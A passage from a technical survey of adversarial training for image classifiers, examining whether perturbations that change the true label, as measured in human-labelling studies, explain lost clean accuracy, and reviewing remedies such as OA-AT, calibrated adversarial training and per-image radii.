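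A network can disagree with people without being excessively invariant, since it could abandon the original label and still choose a different one from the evaluators. The undefended network's 33% also means that standard training did not protect it from most of these examples. Both networks do better at 0.4 than at 0.3, probably because a larger change that alters people's answers is more likely to alter a network's answer too.

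Each human label comes from only a few people. Forty evaluators each judged 50 perturbed digits, for a total of 2,000 judgements. There were at least 350 perturbed digits, so each received fewer than six judgements on average, and a 70% majority could be four people out of five. Careless evaluators are unlikely to have caused many of the label changes, because answers on the unmodified digits were nearly unanimous.

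The hand-made examples at 0.4 are the most convincing. People changed their answer on 88% of them, compared with 37% for the automated method at the same radius, so the automated method must miss many label-changing perturbations. At 0.3, drawing by hand hardly raised the rate, so either label changes are much rarer at that radius or neither method finds them well. Either way, 0.3 is the customary radius for MNIST, and it is already too large for at least about a fifth of the digits.

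### A certificate for the wrong label

Some defences come with a proof that no perturbation within a given radius can change the network's prediction on a given image. Tramèr and colleagues tested one such network, certified at an L∞ radius of 0.4 for 87% of MNIST test images. On their 100 automatically generated examples at that radius, the network gave the original image's label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people chose on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made examples, its label matched people's on 12%.

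The certificate is mathematically correct. The network almost always kept its answer, as certified, but people changed theirs on 37% of one set and 88% of the other. Its disagreement with people therefore comes almost entirely from excessive invariance. An ordinary PGD attack could not have revealed this, because it searches for points where the network's answer changes.

Excessive invariance also increased with the training radius. Among networks trained at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, those with larger radii agreed less often with people on the relabelled digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, although a perturbation of 0.1 is probably too small to change the true label of many digits.

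Adversarial training can make a network miss true label changes even beyond the training radius, where robustness usually doesn't extend. A network trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under PGD at 0.3, yet it was more likely than the undefended network to miss a true change of label at that size. Both can happen because PGD searches for the direction that most damages the network's accuracy, whereas the relabelled digits move towards another digit, and the network's output may hardly change in that direction.

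Rotating and shifting the training digits before attacking them made the networks agree with people more often, but at large radii they still did worse than the undefended network. All the published models in the comparison classified 99% of clean digits correctly, so their clean accuracy did not reveal the problem.

### Larger changes to photographs

A small object in a photograph can matter much more to people than its number of pixels suggests. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another. The changes had L2 norms of 19 and 22, but random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19 changes each color value by about 12.5/255.

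These perturbations are more than six times the usual ImageNet radius of 3.0. At that radius, an attacker who changes each value by 0.3 can alter 100 values, or about 33 pixels, which is less than a 6 × 6 patch. That could cover a very distant bird but not one that fills much of the picture.

For L∞ budgets, Tramèr and colleagues cite three earlier findings:

- At 16/255, Co and colleagues (2018) made an ImageNet photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Both are ImageNet classes, while random changes of the same size mean nothing to a viewer.
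- At 25/255, Sharif and colleagues (2018) reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10.
- At 32/255, Tsipras and colleagues produced CIFAR-10 perturbations that effectively blend one class into another, using a network trained to withstand only very small changes.

The perturbations in the CIFAR-10 findings are much smaller than 54/255, the distance between the closest training images of different classes. Some researchers have nevertheless trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that these networks are already too invariant to changes in the input.

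### Using robust networks to change what people see

Whether people see a different class in a perturbed image depends strongly on which network the attack targets. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, perturbed 224 × 224 photographs using four 50-layer residual networks, one with standard training and three adversarially trained at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online to sort the images into nine classes, including dog, bird and insect. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds. They used trials with plain circles and triangles to estimate how often people answered carelessly, and corrected the results accordingly.

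Perturbations made with the standard network barely affected people at L2 norms up to 30. When the perturbations were made with the network trained at 3.0, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time at a norm of 30. When the researchers targeted a particular class, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with another from the target class had no effect at the same budget. People made errors at the same rate as a similar robust network when the perturbations they saw were about twice as large.

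The 60% figure is better evidence of label changes than the 90% figure, because people had to choose one of the nine classes even if they could no longer recognise anything. Showing the images for longer does not seem to remove the effect, since follow-up tests with viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds gave similar results. People with no time limit might still do better.

An L2 norm of 30 is ten times the customary budget. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because random perturbations of that size don't disrupt people's perception and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each pixel value by about 20/255, which is comparable to the changes in the L∞ reports. People began choosing the target class noticeably more often at much smaller norms, and the researchers estimate that the effect exceeded 10% at about 9, three times the customary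 budget. That estimate is rough, since the same ranking lists values of 47 and 196 for other methods, far outside the range of 0 to 30 over which they say they computed the ranking.

These results suggest that perturbations that change the true label become more common during adversarial training. At the start, the network isn't robust, and attacks on it produce patterns that people ignore. As it becomes robust, the same attack increasingly produces features of other classes.

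### Dividing the ball into two sets

Addepalli and colleagues divide the ball around each image into a label-preserving set and a label-changing set, which they call oracle-invariant and oracle-sensitive. The division depends only on the image, the norm and the radius, whereas excessive invariance also depends on the model. Ideally, the model should keep its prediction throughout the label-preserving set and switch to the new label in the label-changing set. They set no requirement for images that people can't label.

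The researchers describe perturbations within L∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible, and by their account none of them changes the true label. At 16/255, some perturbed images look unchanged and others look partly like another class, such as a frog that has begun to resemble a deer. At 32/255, many perturbations change the true label, and the researchers see no practical value in robustness to every perturbation within that budget. On SVHN, they put the limit of imperceptible changes at 4/255 because many of the house numbers have low contrast.

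They found these limits by looking at examples rather than asking a group of people to label the images, so the figures are rough guides. Their training method even treats changes up to 12/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible.

Contrast may explain the differences between images. Suppose an object is 16/255 brighter than its background everywhere. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can erase the object by darkening it and brightening the background until they match. With 16/255, the attacker can also draw a different object at the original contrast. If the original contrast were 128/255, a budget of 16/255 would leave a difference of at least 96/255, and the object would remain easy to recognise.

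Addepalli and colleagues' examples fit this pattern. On both datasets, low-contrast images changed class at smaller radii, while high-contrast ones kept their class at large radii. The radius also depends on how much of the object would have to change. For example, turning a 1 into a 7 takes only one extra stroke.

How an attack searches also affects whether it finds perturbations that change the true label. Addepalli and colleagues rely on Square and RayS, which don't use the network's gradients, to produce strong label-preserving examples at 16/255. Gradient attacks on an adversarially trained network often produce examples whose true label has changed. Low robust accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 can therefore be partly due to changed labels, while low accuracy under Square is more likely to mean that the network misclassifies images whose true label is the same.

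### What people see at 8/255 on CIFAR-10

The best evidence at the customary radius indicates that perturbations sometimes change the true label, although this seems to be uncommon. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a very large network that reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They then had three members of their research group and GPT-4, a commercial model that can classify images, classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. The three people also classified the clean versions, and all four raters reported their confidence.

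People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. The researchers describe 39% of these as deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. Most of the others were ambiguous images with no clear object.

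Only the deceptive images count as label changes, since an ambiguous image has no definite new class. About 284 images, or 2.8% of the whole test set, were deceptive, compared with 7.3% for all invalid images. A majority required only two of three people, so some deceptive images would fail the 70% rule from the MNIST study.

Some of the disagreement may not come from the attack. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) notes that about 17–18% of individual human labels on clean CIFAR-10 training images are wrong. People who mislabel an image often choose a similar class, such as horse for a deer, and a network may well make the same mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters knew the dataset, so their error rate was probably lower. But the rule for invalid images depends only on the attacked version, so an image that was already unclear before the attack could count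 as invalid.

On the other hand, the study probably misses many possible label changes. AutoAttack searches for perturbations that fool the network, not those most likely to change a person's answer. On MNIST, drawing by hand more than doubled the number of label changes at 0.4, and nobody made a similar effort here. The researchers also did not show people the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. If any of those had changed class, the network's original answer would be an error caused by excessive invariance, but the benchmark would count it as correct.

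The deceptive images show the opposite of excessive invariance, because the attack changed what people saw and the network changed its answer in the same way. The network's score should probably be somewhat higher than 73.71%. Removing the invalid images raises it to 79.49%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes.

They also estimate that people would average 90.46% on the full attacked test set, assuming people would correctly classify all 7,371 images they were not shown. This nearly matches the limit of about 90% that they predict for networks with unlimited training data and computation. The match is weaker support than it seems, partly because their formula for turning loss into accuracy gives 89.8% with one fit and 86.8% with another. The human figure also comes from images made to fool one particular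 network, while the predicted limit is for networks tested on images made to fool them.

This study may differ from the claim that changes at 8/255 are imperceptible partly because it used a different network, and partly because the claim was not based on systematic labelling. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a far more robust network than the ones Addepalli and colleagues used, and attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people notice. Both groups would agree that most attacked images keep their class. The human labels suggest that a few per cent do not, though the true share could be considerably higher or lower.

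Later work adds little firm evidence about how often this happens. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that people at an EPFL lecture agreed with the attack's target label on images perturbed within 8/255. However, they chose from a limited set of classes, which makes agreement easier, and this was a lecture demonstration, not a controlled study.

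A person can notice the noise in a perturbed photograph of a bird and still recognise the bird. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which each participant judged whether 50 bird photographs had been perturbed. The photographs included clean images and versions changed by 1/255 to 8/255. Such a survey measures how visible the perturbations are, but not how often they change the true label.

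Researchers still mostly choose radii by convention. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, uses 8/255 on most datasets but 3/255 on greyscale images of tissue, partly to keep perturbations from changing the images' true labels. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to measure systematically how people respond to much larger perturbations that leave a model's answer unchanged. It also says that whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to these larger ones is an open question.

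The effect on adversarial training depends on how often the training attack itself changes the true label, and that attack is weaker than AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image of a horse that looked like something between a horse and a dog after ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training would still use the label "horse" for it. This single example shows that the problem can occur at the customary radius, but not that it is common enough to lower clean accuracy.

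## Whether demanding the wrong invariance explains the lost accuracy

Label-changing perturbations probably cause only a minor part of the clean accuracy that CIFAR-10 networks lose, though no experiment has isolated their effect. For them to explain the loss, four premises must hold:

1. The ball around a training image contains images that people would label differently.
2. The attack used in training finds them.
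3. Training teaches the network the original label on them.
4. Learning those labels lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

The first three are true in at least some cases. The fourth is much less secure.

### From the ball to the training label

Perturbations within the budget can change the class people see in MNIST images at 0.3, in some CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, and in a few per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. But CIFAR-10 networks already lose a few points of clean accuracy at 2/255, where the perturbations are too faint to change the class people see in many images. Something else must therefore cause the loss at small budgets, and it may well contribute at larger ones too.

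Whether the attack finds perturbed images that people would label differently depends on the network. If the network classifies images roughly as people do, a frog image altered to look like a deer has a high loss under the label "frog", so the attack will move toward it. If the network has already learned to classify such images as frogs, their loss is low and the attack moves toward other images.

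Addepalli and colleagues support the second premise with a model from Tsipras and colleagues that has one strong feature and many weak ones. An attack on a standard classifier moves the weak features, which don't determine the true label, while an attack on a robust classifier has to move the strong feature, which does. This shows only the direction of the attack, because the budget in their analysis can be far too small to reverse the strong feature.

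Ordinary adversarial training satisfies the third premise because its loss uses the original label for every perturbed image. TRADES instead uses the network's own prediction on the clean image, which for training images is usually the same label. In *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) split the adversarial loss into one part for perturbed images whose true label is unchanged and another for those whose true label has changed. They argue that the second part amounts to label noise, and that this explains the severe drop in clean accuracy at large radii. Their formula adds the worst loss of each kind, but training uses only one perturbed version of each image at a time, so only one part applies.

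The comparison with label noise is imperfect because an ordinary mislabelled photograph looks like the photographs in the test set, while a frog perturbed halfway into a deer usually doesn't. A network could classify that perturbed image as a frog and still classify every real photograph of a deer correctly.

### Wrong labels without a loss of clean accuracy

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove conditions under which adversarial training must lower clean accuracy. A classifier is Bayes optimal if it picks the most probable class for every input that occurs, so no other classifier has higher clean accuracy. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, adversarial training produces a Bayes-optimal classifier as long as some Bayes-optimal classifier gives the same prediction everywhere within ε of practically every input. If none does,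 and robustness has enough weight in the objective, the resulting classifier is not Bayes optimal.

Their example has two squares of side 2, separated by a gap of 2. The class matches the square 70% of the time, so the lowest possible error is 30%. When they trained linear classifiers on 100,000 points, clean error stayed at 30% up to an L∞ radius of 1, which is half the gap, and could rise at larger radii.

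No inputs occur in the gap, so a Bayes-optimal classifier may give any answer there. Suppose people saw the class change a quarter of the way across. A model trained to keep the original label up to the halfway point would then be wrong on inputs that never occur, and its clean error would still be 30%. The theorem therefore requires the classes to be about 2ε apart in the data. The CIFAR-10 training images meet this condition at ε = 8/255 and 16/255.

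Suggala and colleagues use studies of human labels to judge whether CIFAR-10 meets the condition, and say the answer is unclear at the usual radii. But human judgements of perturbed images are relevant to the theorem only if such images also occur unperturbed. Perturbed images whose label has changed could still lower clean accuracy because unseen photographs lie closer together than the measured ones, or because data, network size and optimisation are limited.

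MNIST is the clearest case in which wrong labels barely reduce clean accuracy. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, TRADES reached 99.3% clean accuracy at a radius of 0.3 and 99.1% at 0.4. At the larger radius, people relabelled 88% of the hand-made examples.

Ordinary adversarial training at 0.4 failed in the same comparison because the training loss did not fall. Tramèr and colleagues also trained at 0.4, but used a third of that radius in the first epoch. Their network classified 93% of test digits correctly under PGD at 0.3, so its clean accuracy was at least 93%. Both groups trained their networks to predict the original label throughout the ball. Other settings also differed, but the contrast suggests that the difficult start caused the failure more than the wrong labels did.

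### The overly robust features model

Tramèr and colleagues ask why excessive invariance doesn't reduce clean accuracy on MNIST. An overly invariant network can still fit the training set because the set doesn't contain the images it gets wrong. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and they suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not include their relabelled digits.

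The network also does well on new digits, so the data must contain features that people don't use but that predict the label even under large perturbations. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number is fairly predictive of whether a digit is an 8, even under L∞ changes of 0.4, though it should be a very weak predictor across all possible drawings of digits.

Their model has a hidden class z, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and three kinds of feature:

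| Feature | Value | Part it plays |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | z/2 | Its sign is the true label |
| x₂ | z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, otherwise −z | Overly robust feature |
| x₃ to x_(d+2) | Gaussian, mean z/√d, variance k | Weak, easily reversed features |

In the real world, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the true label only 50.5% of the time. People who assemble a dataset discard unusual examples, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the true label 99% of the time. The dataset also contains a small share δ of wrong labels.

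Suppose a classifier outputs the sign of x₂, and an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99. Since x₂ is +1 or −1, the attacker can't reverse its sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy, which is at least 1 − α/2. (The proof overlooks the label noise, which lowers this bound by about δ.) But x₁ is +0.5 or −0.5, so the attacker can reverse its sign, which also reverses the true label. If the attacker does this whenever the classifier was right, the classifier disagrees with people on every input, even though its robust accuracy on a benchmark would still be 99%.

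Under this model's definitions, the sign of x₁ predicts the label as accurately as possible, so the best standard classifier needs no other feature and withstands any change below 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues also claim that this classifier is fragile because it relies partly on the weak features, but that would require x₁ to be harder to learn, a variant they mention in a footnote. The result about x₂ is unaffected.

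### Why CIFAR-10 may differ

In the model, a classifier that relies on x₂ has a clean accuracy of (1 + 1/k)/2, which is 99% at k = 1.02, 90% at k = 1.25 and 83% at k = 1.5. The clean accuracy lost to an excessive radius therefore depends on how well some very robust feature can replace the one people use. There seems to be an excellent replacement in MNIST, but probably not in photographs of animals in different poses, sizes and surroundings, although nobody has measured this.

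CIFAR-10 networks also fail to learn most of the invariance required at large radii. After PGD training at 16/255, a network classified only 27% of test images correctly under a gradient attack at that radius, compared with 90% for the MNIST network at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues expect excessive invariance to show up on complex images only once training can make networks much more robust.

Demanding an invariance that a network can't learn may still do harm. If training keeps penalising the network for classifying a half-changed frog as a deer, it may weaken the features that separate real frogs from real deer. But a perturbed frog that people still recognise as a frog can have the same effect if it is hard enough for the network to classify. The fourth premise therefore has to be tested against the alternative explanation that the images are too difficult.

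Data augmentation is one way to remove the overly robust features. In the model, randomising every feature except x₁ during training would force a classifier to use x₁ and make robustness beyond 0.5 impossible. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by applying ten random rotations and shifts to each digit. They attacked each version with 40 steps of PGD and trained on the most damaging result. Robustness became harder to achieve at larger radii, as they had predicted. At radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only if the radius started at 0.2 and increased by 0.05 every five epochs.

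Those results are for attacked digits. If clean accuracy also fell at large radii with augmentation, that would suggest that overly robust features normally keep clean accuracy from falling on MNIST.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) to stop demanding the original label in full on images that may have changed class. "Oracle" is their word for a human judge. For a maximum radius of 16/255, the method works as follows:

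1. The radius rises from 4/255 to 16/255 during training.
2. For the first three quarters, until the radius reaches 12/255, the method is ordinary adversarial training, built on TRADES and AWP.
3. In the last quarter, every other update uses an attack that raises the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance from the clean image small. The target is the network's prediction on the clean image.
4. The remaining updates use an ordinary PGD attack and a softened target.

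The softened target is:

α · f(clean image) + (1 − α) · f(image perturbed at a reference radius)

The reference radius is at least 16/255, and α falls from 1 to 0.8 over the last quarter of training. Suppose the network gives a clean image a 90% probability of being a frog, and its perturbed version 30%. At the end of training, the target for "frog" is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Even if the perturbed image looks like a deer, the network is still trained to give "frog" most of the probability. Only about one update in eight uses a softened target.

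An 18-layer network trained this way reached 80.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 50.88% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.05% at 16/255. AWP trained at 8/255 reached 80.47%, 49.87% and 19.23%. OA-AT therefore improved robustness at nearly the same clean accuracy. The ablation shows how each part affected clean accuracy:

| Version of OA-AT | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
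|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| No softened targets | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
| No LPIPS constraint | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
| Neither | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |
| Neither, radius fixed at 16/255 | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 | 31.75 |

The rising radius added 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and the two parts aimed at label changes together added 3.1. Removing only the softened targets lowered clean accuracy by 0.95 points, which is small but several times the standard deviation of 0.17 across three runs of the full method. On CIFAR-100, the rising radius added 6.8 points and the other two parts added 2.5.

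Those 3.1 points may not come from corrected labels. The softened target moves towards whatever the network predicts on the perturbed image, whether or not people see a new class. If the network misclassifies an image that is still plainly a frog, the target includes some of that mistake. The LPIPS constraint likewise weakens the attack on every image.

With the two parts, accuracy under GAMA fell at 16/255, which could be harmless if GAMA had changed many of the true labels. But accuracy under the Square attack, which preserves labels, also fell, by 0.85 points, so the network seems to have lost some real robustness at that radius. At 8/255, however, accuracy under GAMA rose by 0.9 points.

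Softening can also help when it isn't tied to changed labels. On CIFAR-100, the researchers added label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others for every image, and gradually increased the learning rate at the start of training. Clean accuracy rose from 60.27% to 61.70%, the same 1.43-point gain that OA-AT's softened targets had produced. But with AWP on the same architecture and data augmentation, the two additions barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 59.88% to 59.82%.

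The OA-AT results may also underestimate the harm from wrong labels, because the method corrects them only slightly and rarely. A complete correction might recover more than 3.1 points. In the reported results, though, the network is still about 15 points less accurate than a well-trained standard network of the same depth.

### Calibrated Adversarial Training

Huang and colleagues change the perturbation instead of the target. A second network takes the image and its perturbation as input and produces a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the perturbation by this mask shrinks it in some places and leaves it nearly intact in others. The classifier then trains on the image with the masked perturbation.

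The mask network has two goals. The classifier's prediction on the masked image should stay close to its prediction on the fully perturbed one, and the classifier should still give the masked image its original label. The weight β₁ controls the second goal. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an 18-layer network, the results were:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.0 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
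| Calibrated, β₁ = 0.05 | 84.1 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| Calibrated, β₁ = 0.1 | 85.9 | 53.4 | 50.4 |
| Calibrated, β₁ = 0.3 | 88.0 | 49.9 | 47.8 |

The C&W attack here is PGD with a loss based on the gap between class scores. At β₁ = 0.1, clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with ordinary training, and robustness to this attack was only 0.5 points lower. Removing the mask clearly lowered clean accuracy, while removing the extra weight the method gives to misclassified clean images made only a slight difference.

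These gains are hard to attribute to preserved labels because the method uses the classifier itself to check whether a perturbed image keeps its original label. If a perturbed image still looks like a frog to people but the classifier mislabels it, the mask network learns to shrink that perturbation too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a large β₁ makes the perturbations weaker.

The masks for MNIST fit their explanation better. They are low on the digit and high on the background, so they protect the strokes that people read. But clean accuracy on MNIST was between 99.1% and 99.3% with or without calibration, so preserving labels could hardly have improved it.

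### Changing the definition of robust error

Another response is to change what counts as an error. Suggala and colleagues define robustness relative to a reference classifier g, such as a human judge, and let the attacker use only perturbations that leave g's answer unchanged:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with g(x + δ) = g(x)

If g is Bayes optimal, it never fails under this definition, since the attacker isn't allowed to change g's answer. It also has the highest possible clean accuracy, so it minimises both clean and adversarial error, and the trade-off disappears at every radius. But this shows only that such a classifier exists. The definition also doesn't penalise a classifier for keeping the old label after g's answer has changed, so excessive invariance remains possible.

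The calibrated robust error of Huang and colleagues compares the classifier's prediction with the true label at every point in the ball, so it penalises a classifier that keeps the same prediction where the true label changes. They prove that this error is never smaller than the ordinary robust error, as long as the classifier's boundary differs from the true one. The condition is needed because a perfect classifier has no calibrated error but still has ordinary robust error wherever the true label changes inside a ball.

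Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, do the same for probabilities. Let p(x) be the true class probabilities at x, f(x) the network's, and x′ any point in the ball around x:

ordinary robust error: average of max over x′ of KL( p(x), f(x′) )

revised robust error: average of max over x′ of KL( p(x′), f(x′) )

The ordinary error requires the network to give the same probabilities throughout the ball, while the revised error requires it to follow the true probabilities as they change. Only the revised error is always zero when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training points, minimising the ordinary error gave an overly smooth curve, while minimising the revised one came close to the true probabilities.

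For photographs, nobody knows p(x′). Pang and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds when a true distance replaces the KL divergence. With R for the ordinary error, S for the revised one, and C for the largest change in the true probabilities within a ball, averaged over images:

|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C

Lowering R helps at first, but once R is below C, lowering it further raises the bound on S. In the example, C was about 0.12, and the revised error began to rise at roughly that point. The bound is tight when the true probabilities hardly change, and loose at large radii, where label changes matter most.

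In practice, they keep the original labels and replace the KL divergence with squared error. Squared error between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2, while the KL divergence grows without limit as the network becomes confident of another class. Training therefore pushes the network less strongly to answer "frog" when the perturbation has turned a frog into a deer, but it also pushes less strongly towards the original label on every other difficult image. Good results with this loss could come from either effect.

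A loss of clean accuracy can sometimes be avoided without changing the definition of robust error. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which several classifiers all minimise the ordinary robust error but differ in clean accuracy. This can also happen in the overly robust features model. At a radius of 0.99, a classifier can follow x₂ almost everywhere but switch to x₁ in small regions around the clean inputs where x₂ is misleading, so that it labels every clean input correctly. These regions lie just outside the balls around the other inputs, so the classifier is as robust as one that follows x₂ everywhere.

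### Separating wrong labels from hard images

To test the fourth premise, an experiment would have to correct labels without also making training easier. Researchers could collect human labels for perturbed CIFAR-10 training images at 16/255 and use them to train an automatic judge, because the attacks change as the network learns. They would then train copies of one network with the same rising radius and treat the perturbed images in four ways:

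- keep the original label on all of them;
- give those that have changed class their new label, at full probability;
- leave out those that have changed class;
- leave out an equal number that have kept their class but have an equally high loss.

If wrong labels reduce clean accuracy, leaving out the changed images should help more than leaving out equally hard ones. If difficulty is the cause, both should help about equally. The new labels are a further check because they give one class full probability and so don't soften the target.

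A simpler control would use OA-AT's softened targets at 4/255, where perturbations should change few true labels. Any gain in clean accuracy would then come mostly from easier training. If run-to-run variation is as small as Addepalli and colleagues report, a few runs with and without the softened targets should be enough to detect a one-point difference.

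## Giving each training image its own radius

Adversarial training normally applies one radius to every image, although some images lie much closer than others to the network's decision boundary. Several methods set a separate radius for each image. On CIFAR-10, their reported clean accuracy is one to four points higher than that of fixed-radius training, at roughly equal robustness. The largest gain comes from a study that measured robustness only with PGD, and the gains checked with AutoAttack are below two points.

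A network might correctly classify three images that lie at L∞ distances of 4/255, 10/255 and 20/255 from its decision boundary. Adversarial training with a fixed radius of 8/255 trains the network to predict the original label everywhere within that distance of each image. The network already does this for the images at 10/255 and 20/255. For the image at 4/255, it has to move the boundary back by another 4/255, and it will then misclassify any unseen images of another class that lie in that space. The image at 20/255 could be given a radius more than twice as large without moving the boundary. Using a smaller radius for images near the boundary should therefore recover clean accuracy, and using a larger one for images farther away should maintain robustness.

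### Raising and lowering the radius during training

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store a separate radius r for every training image. Their method, IAAT, updates it once per epoch:

1. Attack the image with PGD at radius r + γ. If the network still gives the correct label, the candidate radius is r + γ.
2. If that attack succeeds, attack again at r. If the network withstands this, the candidate is r.
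3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is r − γ.
4. Set the new radius to (1 − β) · r + β · candidate.

The network then trains on the image perturbed within its new radius. If the network misclassifies the clean image, it trains on the clean image instead.

On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9/255 and β is 0.1, so a radius changes by at most 0.19/255 per epoch and one unusual attack result has little effect. Suppose the three images start with a radius of 8/255, the boundary stays still and PGD always finds it. The image 4/255 from the boundary is misclassified under both attacks, so its radius shrinks for 22 epochs and settles at 3.8/255. The image at 10/255 is still classified correctly at 9.9/255, so its radius rises once, to 8.2/255, and stops. The radius of the image at 20/255 grows for 54 epochs and stops at 18.3/255. In real training the boundary moves, so the radii keep adjusting.

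An untrained network classifies images at random, so almost every attack on it succeeds and the radii would shrink rapidly. Balaji and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up of five or ten epochs in which every image has a radius of 8/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured against 1,000-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
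| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.21 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Fixed, 8/255 | 83.20 | 42.36 |
| ResNet-18 | IAAT | 87.26 | 41.16 |
| ResNet-18 | IAAT without warm-up | 89.62 | 38.08 |
| Wide ResNet-32-10 | Fixed, 8/255 | 86.85 | 44.84 |
| Wide ResNet-32-10 | IAAT | 91.34 | 46.54 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the wide IAAT network a clean accuracy of 90.67%, with the same robust accuracy, so its gain is either 4.5 or 3.8 points.)

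A smaller fixed radius would also raise clean accuracy and lower robustness. To rule this out as the explanation, Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and IAAT gave a better combination of clean accuracy and robustness than any of them. Clean accuracy also improved even though the average radius under IAAT rose to about 11/255, larger than in ordinary adversarial training. This suggests that the loss of clean accuracy depends on which images get the large radii and not only on the average radius. But IAAT also stops perturbing misclassified images, and some of the gain may come from that.

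On CIFAR-100 the gain in clean accuracy was larger, but the loss of robust accuracy was also larger. ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 55.11% to 63.90%, while its robust accuracy fell from 19.91% to 17.11%. That drop is about a seventh of the original robust accuracy, though Balaji and colleagues call it marginal.

The ImageNet experiment used a fixed radius of 16/255 as its baseline, four times the usual radius. The attacker had to make the network predict a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any error at all.

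| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 16/255 | 50.99 | 50.89 | 49.11 | 44.71 | 35.82 |
| IAAT | 62.71 | 61.52 | 54.63 | 39.90 | 22.72 |

IAAT added 11.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 13.1 points of robustness at 16/255. The comparison includes no smaller fixed radius, and ordinary training at 8/255 might have produced a similar tradeoff.

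The measured distances between CIFAR-10 images show that balls of radius 8/255 around images of different classes in the dataset do not overlap, although Balaji and colleagues justify the method by saying that they do. Their example is a bird that a perturbation turns into something like a deer, but no such deer appears in the training set, so the example shows a change in the true label. They also show that many images with small radii look ambiguous. However, the update rule depends only on the network's answer, so a clear photograph of a bird that is difficult for the network gets the same small radius as a photograph that people would disagree about.

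### Training at the boundary itself

The margin of a correctly classified image is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) describe max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which tries to enlarge every margin up to a cap, d_max. This is difficult because computing a margin requires a search, and the result changes whenever the weights do.

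The solution is easiest to see along a single direction. Let L(d, θ) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, after a perturbation of length d. L is negative while the network is right and zero at the boundary, so the margin satisfies L(d, θ) = 0. If a small change Δθ in the weights moves the boundary, this equation must still hold at the new margin, which gives:

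(∂L/∂d) · Δd + (∂L/∂θ) · Δθ = 0

Δd = −(∂L/∂θ) · Δθ / (∂L/∂d)

The derivative ∂L/∂d is positive, because L rises as the perturbation crosses the boundary. Any weight change that lowers L at the boundary point therefore increases the margin. Adversarial training lowers the loss at perturbed images, so maximising the margin amounts to adversarial training at each image's own distance from the boundary. Ding and colleagues prove versions of this for many dimensions and for non-smooth networks, provided the shortest successful perturbation is unique.

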